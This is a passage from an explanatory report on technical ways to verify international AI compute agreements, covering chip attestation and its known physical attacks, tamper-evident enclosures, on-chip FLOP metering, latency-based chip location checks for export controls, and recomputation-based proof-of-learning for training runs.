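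The design assumes a fairly powerful attacker. Gu and colleagues list someone who controls the host's operating system, intercepts data on its way to the GPU, tries to install altered firmware or physically removes the GPU. The design doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to reach the wiring inside. Such attacks are difficult and likely to ruin the chip, but this is less of an obstacle for a government with 100,000 chips, which could ruin hundreds while learning, than for an attacker with only one.

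Some physical attacks are much cheaper. In October 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, SecurityWeek reported. They said they had used equipment costing less than $1,000 to defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD server platforms, and with it Nvidia's GPU attestation.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that it does not promise its technology will resist physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

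The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud company that employs guards and has a reputation to protect. It is much less helpful for a treaty, because the guards work for the prover. Before TEE.fail, Scher and Thiergart warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location in checks that rely on that key.

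AMD has since fixed at least one flaw that it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* acknowledges that the attack required physical access, but the company began releasing a fix in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. A chip maker may therefore fix an out-of-scope flaw, but a verifier can't count on it.

Flaws that an attacker can exploit through software are easier to handle. In April 2026, AMD disclosed one that could let a machine's administrator interfere with a protected virtual machine (*SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*). New firmware corrects it, and the attestation report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject any machine that hasn't installed the update. This helps only with flaws that somebody has found and disclosed.

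After the attacks of 2025, a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, called for a separate signed statement about who physically controls a machine and whether it is protected from tampering. Processor makers don't provide this, so someone else would have to inspect the machine, and the verifier would have to trust that inspector too.

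### Sealing the chip

One way to deal with physical attacks is to put the chip in an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a visible or electronic sign if someone opens it, and a tamper-responsive one disables the chip.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. A promise about future use needs stronger protection against tampering, because a government might openly break the agreement and remove the controls. Ansari also prefers tamper evidence to the unrealistic goal of making chips tamper-proof, and compares it to the seals nuclear inspectors use.

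The verifier can check a random sample of the seals. Suppose a prover has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. The chance that they miss all the tampered ones is about 0.99^300, or 5%. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a broken seal and that the prover has declared all its chips. Inspectors also have to visit the building, unless the enclosure can report tampering electronically.

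### A processor that counts FLOP

A sealed chip still doesn't record how much training it has done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to do this. The design, known as FlexHEG, combines a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of the design.

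The verifier might want to check, for example, that no training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The guarantee processor would count the chip's operations by monitoring its instructions and the data going in and out. Because a large run uses many chips, their guarantee processors would exchange encrypted messages to produce a combined count. The verifier would receive a signed statement that the run stayed below the limit, without seeing the model or the training data.

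The guarantee processor also has to determine what the chip is calculating. The developer could declare the calculations in advance, so that the processor can compare them with what it finds in the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design places the processor in the path of the data, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip's reports about its work. This could involve modifying the network card that connects the chip to other chips, which companies other than the chip maker might be able to do.

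Unlike a fixed meter, the guarantee processor could accept new rules, which is useful because a FLOP limit may become outdated. But someone could also use an update to cheat or to take control of another party's chips. Under the proposal, an update would take effect only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it.

Ansari compares FlexHEG with two other ways of metering chips:

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
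|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | Blocks spread across the chip reduce a usage allowance as it works | The blocks have no single protective enclosure |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor in an enclosure monitors the chip | Everything depends on one processor, which may also slow the chip |
| Existing performance counters | New logic uses counters already on the chip | Firmware can access the counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging |

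Each small block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari would start with the existing counters, for domestic rules with cooperative companies, and use something like FlexHEG where the verifier needs more assurance.

None of this technology is ready to use. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as needing research and development because nobody had a working prototype of the full mechanism. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power from outside, but that falls far short of reliably counting FLOP across a data centre.

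Their target was large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. They estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build the hardware into their leading designs. Older, unmodified chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for frontier AI, which would happen between 2030 and 2034 if the makers started today.

Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster than building it into new ones. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then retrofitted. But a separate component is easier to disconnect than one built into the chip, so the enclosure would have to be better.

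### Attesting a whole data centre

A verifier could also extend attestation from individual chips to a whole data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking the reports from all its processors and network equipment with tamper-evident cameras and entry records. Outsiders could then check what the data centre was running and whether anyone had opened the machines. Aarne says the proposal still needs research and common standards.

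Nvidia already offers attestation for several network cards and for the switches that connect its Rubin GPUs, according to *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But valid reports from several devices don't automatically show that the devices belong to the same machine, because a prover could pass a challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and return its answer. Two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed this among the problems the industry still had to solve, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards.

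Yin and Wang found a more specific gap on Blackwell servers. The server's owner controls the software that sets which GPUs can communicate through the switches. A customer could verify the GPUs and the host processor, but not that software or the routes it had set. This is a privacy risk for ordinary customers. A verifier would also worry about it because the connections determine which chips can work together on a training run.

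The cameras have the same weakness as the chips. A signed video shows that the camera recorded it, but not that the camera was pointing at the only entrance. Someone the verifier trusts has to install the system and check the building at least once. After that, the verifier could do much of the monitoring remotely.

### Who holds the signing keys?

Even with perfect seals, attestation replaces trust in the prover with trust in the chip maker. Nvidia installs the private keys, issues the certificates and decides which ones to revoke. It also maintains the list of expected fingerprints and runs a cloud service that checks reports and signs the results. A verifier can check reports on its own computer instead, but it still needs Nvidia's certificates and fingerprints.

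Anyone who controlled Nvidia's certificate-signing keys could create a valid identity for a GPU that doesn't exist or approve firmware that reported false information. The verifier would see correct signatures in both cases, because a signature proves who signed something but not whether it is true.

The risk that a chip maker would forge reports depends on who is checking whom. A European regulator checking a company that rents Nvidia GPUs may reasonably decide that Nvidia has little to gain from forging them. But if Google used the AI chips it designs to attest to its own training runs, the company being checked would also be the chip maker.

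The problem is worse between rival states. China would have to consider whether the US government could order Nvidia to help hide American training runs. The United States would have the same concern about reports from Huawei chips in China. A state accused of cheating could also claim that the chipmaker had forged the evidence against it, and the chipmaker would struggle to prove otherwise.

Nvidia has denied such suspicions in a statement quoted by 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*: "There are no back doors in Nvidia chips. No kill switches. No spyware." Outsiders have little means of checking this, though it may well be true. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish for certain which of the H100's security processors handles attestation, because an Nvidia talk and the company's patents conflicted on this point. They also found about 1,000 hardware settings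 that the host could still read in protected mode, and asked Nvidia what they were for.

Under the terms for the research and development version of its service, Nvidia collects the user's IP address and identifying information about the GPU. A government might not want to give an American company a list of its chips and where they connect from.

FlexHEG's designers want to reduce this dependence by making the guarantee processor's design public, so that each side's experts can look for back doors. According to Ansari, they recommend starting from existing open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. A public design is more promising than asking rivals to trust a closed chip, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Experts could check by taking apart a random sample of finished processors, but this would destroy those processors, and both sides would have to agree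 on who chooses the sample.

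## Can a verifier tell where the chips are?

A signed attestation report identifies a chip but doesn't include its location. A verifier can work out roughly where the chip is by timing how long its signed reply takes to arrive, since no signal travels faster than light.

People want to verify where AI chips are mainly because of American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was happening.

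### From delay to distance

In 2024, Brass and Aarne made an early proposal for timing AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by an American think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The basic check has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
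3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server at a known location within 1 millisecond is within 100 km of it. A chip that answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds is within 500 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a round trip by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

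Real replies are slower than this because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays data, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 50 km away might take 4 milliseconds to reply, in which case the verifier knows only that it is within 400 km. The verifier may subtract only the shortest time the chip could need to sign.

All these delays make a chip look further away than it is. The owner can add more delay, but gains nothing if the verifier accepts only fast replies. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore could be in China, or in Malaysia on a bad connection, so the verifier should treat the test as failed. An accomplice beside the landmark can't speed up the reply, because only the chip has the key, so the nonce has to reach the chip and the signature has to come back.

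Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could use very fast private links to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. Whether this works depends on how the verifier converts delay into distance. If it assumes that signals take the usual internet detours, it might conclude from a 10-millisecond round trip that the chip is within 500 km, and an unusually direct link would fool it. Using the physical limit for fibre would raise that distance to 1,000 km, which allows for the most direct cable possible. Radio signals are faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would take a 1-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 150 km.

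With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Scher and Thiergart describe the method as "relatively low precision". It can tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that borders are harder. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need replies within about a millisecond. Alpay and Alpay use delays only to reject false claims about location, which is easier than finding a chip whose owner wants to hide it.

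### If the key gets out

The method depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer next to the landmark and move the chip to another country. The computer would still send fast replies with valid signatures. Physical attacks have already defeated attestation on current platforms, so key extraction is a serious worry when the suspected cheater is a government.

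Avellar and Grunewald add that an adversary who took control of a landmark could fake the timings directly. They suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a central register of where each chip should be.

Engineers have tried a basic version of the method on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They take these figures from Brass and Aarne, who were arguing for the idea.

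### CSET's comparison of methods

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a more sceptical assessment by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. The paper judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | What happens | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the chips | Meets all four criteria |
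| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends requested chips to the verifier | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | Inspectors watch the site by camera | Not secure enough |
| Inventory software | Software keeps a record of the owner's chips | Not secure enough |
| GPS | The verifier uses satellite signals to locate the chip | Not secure enough |
| Network topology | The verifier infers location from the networks the chip connects to | Not secure enough |
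| Response time | Landmarks time the chip's replies | Meets all four criteria |

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said that timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the strongest system would combine timing with a few inspections to follow up leads. But it recommends that regulators at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, and decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one.

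"More cost-effective" is a comparison between two methods, and CSET is much more guarded about how well timing works in absolute terms. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It expects timing to give investigators leads and make smuggling harder. Feldgoise expects some smugglers to give up but thinks no one can know how many.

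Nobody knows how many chips go missing. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, but researchers have to guess the rest. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90% is. One estimate is that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

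Unlike CSET, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of mail-in inspections as high. In their version, the US government picks chips at random by serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. They admit that an owner might send a replica or move a serial number to a different chip, which is the kind of security problem that concerns CSET.

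They also argue that the requests would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace about 0.45% of these GPUs a year. This holds if the sample comes from a whole country's chips, since a country with 200,000 chips would routinely replace about 900 a year and the government would request only 60. Checking a single buyer is more disruptive. If a buyer has diverted 5% of its 2,000 chips, the government needs to request about 60 to have a 95% chance of picking a missing one, but that buyer would normally replace only nine a year.

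Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with real-looking serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. An inspector who asked each machine to sign a nonce (a random number used only once) would have caught the dummies, because they can't produce a signature.

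### Chips in transit

Timing works only once a chip is running and connected to a network, but many diversions happen earlier, while the chip is boxed up between the factory and the data centre. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traces shipments to China through Southeast Asia, as well as purchases by universities.

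American officials have used a simpler method. They hid tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

A register could reveal some diversions after the fact. If a buyer in Malaysia was supposed to install 1,000 chips by June and only 700 have ever responded to a landmark, investigators would know which 300 to ask about, but not where they went. CSET wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales, because otherwise each owner could blame the next.

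### What Nvidia offers

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Avellar and Grunewald say that Nvidia is also developing a location check based on communication delays between chips and its own servers, which will reportedly come first to Blackwell chips.

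The software is optional. An honest company can use it to show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

Nvidia has said less in public about whether a compulsory system would work. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports one, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the proposed rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. "Untested" seems fair for a worldwide system, but "infeasible" doesn't, because H100 owners can already get signed replies from their chips.

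### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them.

The mechanism could be something other than timing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) counts about four options, including periodic site audits, from which the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. The visits therefore need to be random or at very short notice.

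The Act isn't law as of early December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-export measures for the final bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress is expected to release the final text in December.

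### Objections

Mark Dalton argues in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that chip tracking would give hackers a new place to try to break in. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the Act, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and couldn't reveal what the chip was computing. This describes software that works as intended, but new firmware can have bugs, and io.net's security breach happened while the company was adding its own checks.

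On privacy, the Center for AI Safety says that operators already record much more about each GPU, such as its power use and temperature. But verification changes who sees the data. A customer may be willing to let its cloud company know which building a chip is in, but not a foreign government.

Chinese distrust is harder to overcome. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip and referred to American calls for tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns more broadly that foreign buyers may distrust tracked American chips. A location check is not a kill switch, as supporters of the Act point out, but Brass and Aarne suggested that regulators might one day use location data to lock or slow down chips remotely, once chips had the necessary controls. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks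 could lead to remote controls.

CSET proposes that an independent organisation run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. This may reassure a company in Singapore, but it would reassure China less because the US government would certify the organisation.

Some data centres also keep their chips off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety points out that the Act would let their owners use on-site audits instead. This protects honest owners, but it means that when a chip doesn't respond, someone has to visit to find out whether it is in a secure laboratory or in another country.

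### What location adds to a compute claim

Attestation can already show that a developer has access to at least, say, 10,000 genuine GPUs. If the same GPUs answer a nearby landmark within a millisecond, the verifier knows they are all within 100 km of it, as long as their keys are safe. Challenging several sites at once also stops two developers from passing with the same borrowed chips, because a chip can't be near two landmarks that are far apart.

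A location check doesn't cover chips the developer hasn't declared, and it doesn't reveal how the declared ones are used. A GPU can sign a nonce while it trains a model, serves customers or sits idle, and the person using it may be far away. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. To tell these uses apart, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide each customer, which requires access to the companies' records.

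## Can a training run be checked by recomputing parts of it?

A developer that truthfully reports where its chips are can still lie about what it trained on them. To check a claim about training, the verifier can ask for a detailed record of the run, repeat parts of the run on other chips and compare the results. Researchers call this recomputation.

### The training record

Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called its weights, in many small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of training data through the model, calculate how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors, and make the changes. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, and everything that went into it, can repeat it. A complete record therefore contains:

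- the training data, and the order in which the model saw it
- the settings, such as the model's design and how large a change each step makes
- the random seeds, short numbers that determine the software's random choices, including the model's initial weights
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals

Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints anyway, so keeping a record doesn't require a new way of training.

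The developer also has to commit to the record as training proceeds. It sends the verifier a fingerprint of the data and settings at the start, then a fingerprint of each checkpoint as it is saved. The developer sends these before it knows which parts the verifier will ask to see, and it can't later change the early parts to fit how the run turned out.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking such a record by repeating parts of it. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let a company check training that it had farmed out to other people's computers. The verifier works as follows:

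1. It checks that the initial weights look random, as they should at the start of training. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
2. It picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the recorded steps with the recorded data.
4. It measures how far its own weights are from the later checkpoint, and accepts the pair if the distance is below a set tolerance.

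Without the first check, a developer could train a model in secret and present the result as the starting point of a much shorter run. In experiments with two image classifiers, a standard statistical test detected that the weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other.

### How many segments to check

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Fortunately, the verifier can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share f of the segments between checkpoints is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

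1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks will find at least one false segment with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, as with the seals on chips. If 10% are false, 29 checks are enough for the same probability. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run.

The amount of computation the checks require depends on how finely the checkpoints divide the run. Take the earlier example of 100,000 chips training for 29 days. If the checkpoints divide the run into 10,000 segments, recomputing 300 of them repeats 3% of the work, which would take 1,000 chips about three months. With 100,000 segments, it would take about nine days. But a checkpoint of a large model can take up several terabytes, so the developer would have to store hundreds of thousands of terabytes.

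If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it just 3% of the time. A single false segment can conceal a lot of undeclared training, even though a few missing batches hardly change a FLOP total. The verifier therefore also needs a test that takes little compute and can be run on every segment. For example, it could measure how far the weights moved in each segment and rerun any segment where they moved unusually far.

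### Why honest reruns differ

Chips that add numbers in different orders get slightly different totals, which helps to identify GPUs but prevents exact reruns. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes of mismatches. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some software rounds once and some rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different platforms also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

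Each difference is tiny, but they accumulate because every step starts from the result of the last one. Jia and colleagues measured this on an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. When they repeated a single step, the new weights differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the entire run with the same initial weights, data order and settings, the difference was 96% of that distance. A software setting meant to make training repeatable reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training a lot and didn't help with a second, larger classifier.

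The verifier can only repeat short stretches of a training run, and it has to tolerate small differences. Within these limits, *SciCheck* (2026) treats a few steps from a committed checkpoint as repeatable apart from rounding, but judges whole runs by whether they look like something the declared procedure would produce.

A check that tolerates honest errors can also accept forged records. Zhang and others, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and Fang, Jia and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), both produced false records that passed proof-of-learning's checks. Fang and colleagues, who included several of the original scheme's creators, thought stricter settings would stop Zhang's forgeries but not their own.

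They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. To set the best tolerance, the verifier would need a precise model of the noise in training, which doesn't exist. The verifier would also need a proof that someone who already has the final weights can't make up a plausible training history with less compute than training takes, and such a proof depends on open problems in learning theory. They considered commitments a promising approach.

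A government is also a harder opponent than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind. A thief may have the stolen model and its training data, but doesn't know the random choices made during training and wants to avoid the cost of repeating the run. A government hiding a training run knows the model's true history and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a convincing false history.

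### Snapshots from the chips

A training record is harder to forge if it must match evidence collected from the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the firmware of AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, at random times, and store its fingerprint where the owner can't change it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For every snapshot they found, the owner would have to produce a record of the training that led to exactly those weights.

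A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only part of it. But even a small part contains millions of numbers, which depend on the data, settings and seeds of the whole run. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could find a false training history that led to the same numbers, but left proving this to future work.

The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run. In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips involved will have saved at least one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance (4% × 95%) of holding evidence. Inspecting five chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot from the run within the year.

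Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the same owner would face around 24,000 inspections a year. The figures also assume that a run reaches twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before the run passed the limit wouldn't show a violation.

Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and it can't easily distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The design also isn't fully remote. The chips could report their snapshots over a network, but Shavit expected a determined state to tamper with the chips, so inspectors would have to visit them or have them sent to a neutral site.

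### Tying the run to its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pointed out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that statistical tests for random initial weights are loose enough for a cheat to exploit. In their scheme, the developer hashes the whole dataset to produce the random seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order. This makes it very hard to take a finished model and design a false dataset that would have produced it.

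The verifier can also test every segment with little computation. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore take 1% of each segment's data and check that the advantage appears at the right checkpoint. Together with checking the seed, this adds about 1.3% to the computation required for the run.

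In experiments with a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the test exposed made-up checkpoints and was good at detecting when a developer had skipped some of the declared data. It couldn't detect extra, undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Rerunning a segment reveals extra data in that segment, but a modest amount added to only a few segments would probably go undetected.

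Choi and colleagues called their methods heuristic, meaning they work against known attacks but have no proof of security. The methods also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The model generates this data during training, so the developer can't derive a seed from it at the start. This gap matters more than it did in 2023, because AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

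### Exact reruns

If a rerun gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could compare fingerprints of the weights and wouldn't need a tolerance. This doesn't work when the weights differ even slightly, because the fingerprints won't match.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained small models, the largest with 117 million parameters, and got identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU. They calculated with more digits than needed and then rounded the results, which removes most differences between chips. Occasionally a result lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and another rounds down, so the developer records which way it rounded in these cases and the verifier does the same.

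In the prototype, recording the choices increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic, which is slow on AI chips, so training a frontier model this way would be very expensive.

Exact results also make it easier to settle disputes. If an auditor repeats the run and gets a different model, the two sides compare fingerprints from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a million checkpoints, they need about 20 comparisons to find the first segment where they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only that segment.

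AI companies have since made exact reruns much more practical. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use deterministic software, which gives the same result every time on the same hardware, in their production training runs. Thinking Machines reports an overhead of 5%, and DeepSeek describes its own as minimal. *OVIG* (2026) still calls exact reruns difficult to deploy in optimised training and compares results within a measured tolerance instead. That objection looks weaker if companies already train large models this way.

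A result that is repeatable on one type of chip may still differ on another. An American verifier checking a run on Huawei chips would need its own Huawei chips, which it might not trust.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn tried to remove this restriction. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, using software that does every calculation in the same order on every device. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. They also published the data, the code and checkpoints saved every 100 steps, so that volunteers can divide the checking among themselves. However, their matrix multiplications run several times slower than standard ones. A regulator could hardly ask a company to accept that slowdown for a frontier model when software that is reproducible on a single type of chip reduces speed by about 5%.

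*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduced the overhead of keeping the record. At every step, the software computes a short summary of the weights and adds its fingerprint to a chain that nobody can later edit. A cheat would have to alter many weights at once to leave the summary unchanged, which makes the change easier to catch when the software occasionally reruns a step. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

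The goal was to let researchers back up claims in published papers. The practical version runs a disguised program on the developer's own machine and assumes the developer can't imitate or modify it. That assumption may be good enough for conference papers, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty.

### From a record to a FLOP total

According to Ansari, compute thresholds in the EU and the United States have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. A verified training record could provide a check because it contains the model's size, the number of steps and the amount of data in each step. The verifier can use these to estimate total compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters trained for a million steps of 10 million tokens each would process 10 trillion tokens and use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,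 slightly above the EU's threshold.

Unlike a puzzle, a good record also puts an upper bound on the training of one particular model. If the initial weights were random, and an unbroken series of genuine steps leads from them to the model the developer sells, that model cannot have had any training outside the record. The verifier can rely on this bound only to the extent that its checks rule out forgery.

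The European Commission's compute total for the largest models includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but the record doesn't show how much that was. To check this part of the total, the verifier needs records of how the developer ran the models that generated the data.

Those records may be easier to check than training itself. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, without slowing the original work, if the developer recorded details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and the software versions. The finding does not apply to software that uses certain operations whose order varies from run to run. Checking a sample would take at most a few hundred ordinary processors, however large the data centre. The same approach could be used to check the attempts a model makes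 during reinforcement learning.

Compute can be counted twice when models share part of their training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, then trains two copies of it into specialised versions, using another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for each. Each version has a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the two totals gives 2.2 × 10^25, but the chips performed only 1.4 × 10^25, because they trained the base model once.

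A limit on each model applies to its cumulative total, so the base model's computing counts towards both versions. A limit on a developer's total computing, or a comparison with what its chips could have done, should include the base model only once. A dishonest developer would prefer to report three unrelated runs of 8, 3 and 3 × 10^24 operations, because each is under the EU's threshold. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. Jia and colleagues would also allow other starting points if each has its own verified record.

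Chips also sometimes do the same work twice. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and recalculate them later in the same step. Recalculating all of them raises the number of operations from about 6 to about 8 per parameter per token, so the chips do a third more work than the formula gives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes duplicated operations among the details that compute accounting has to handle.

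The final model's history leaves out the compute used in discarded runs. When a machine fails, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. It may also abandon a run after a week because the model isn't improving, or train dozens of small models to choose the settings for a big one. The developer may be entitled to leave some of this work out of the legal compute total as exploratory research.

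But if the chips could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the record accounts for 1.2 × 10^25, the verifier can't tell whether the rest was idle time, failed experiments or a secret model. Shavit would therefore require records of every run that inspectors find traces of, including small ones. Even then, the verifier needs other evidence to find work that the developer left out of the records.

### Who holds the data and weights?

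Repeating a training step requires the weights, the data and the training code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the verifier receives all of them and promises to keep them safe. A company might accept this if the verifier were its own government, but no state would give its best model to a rival.

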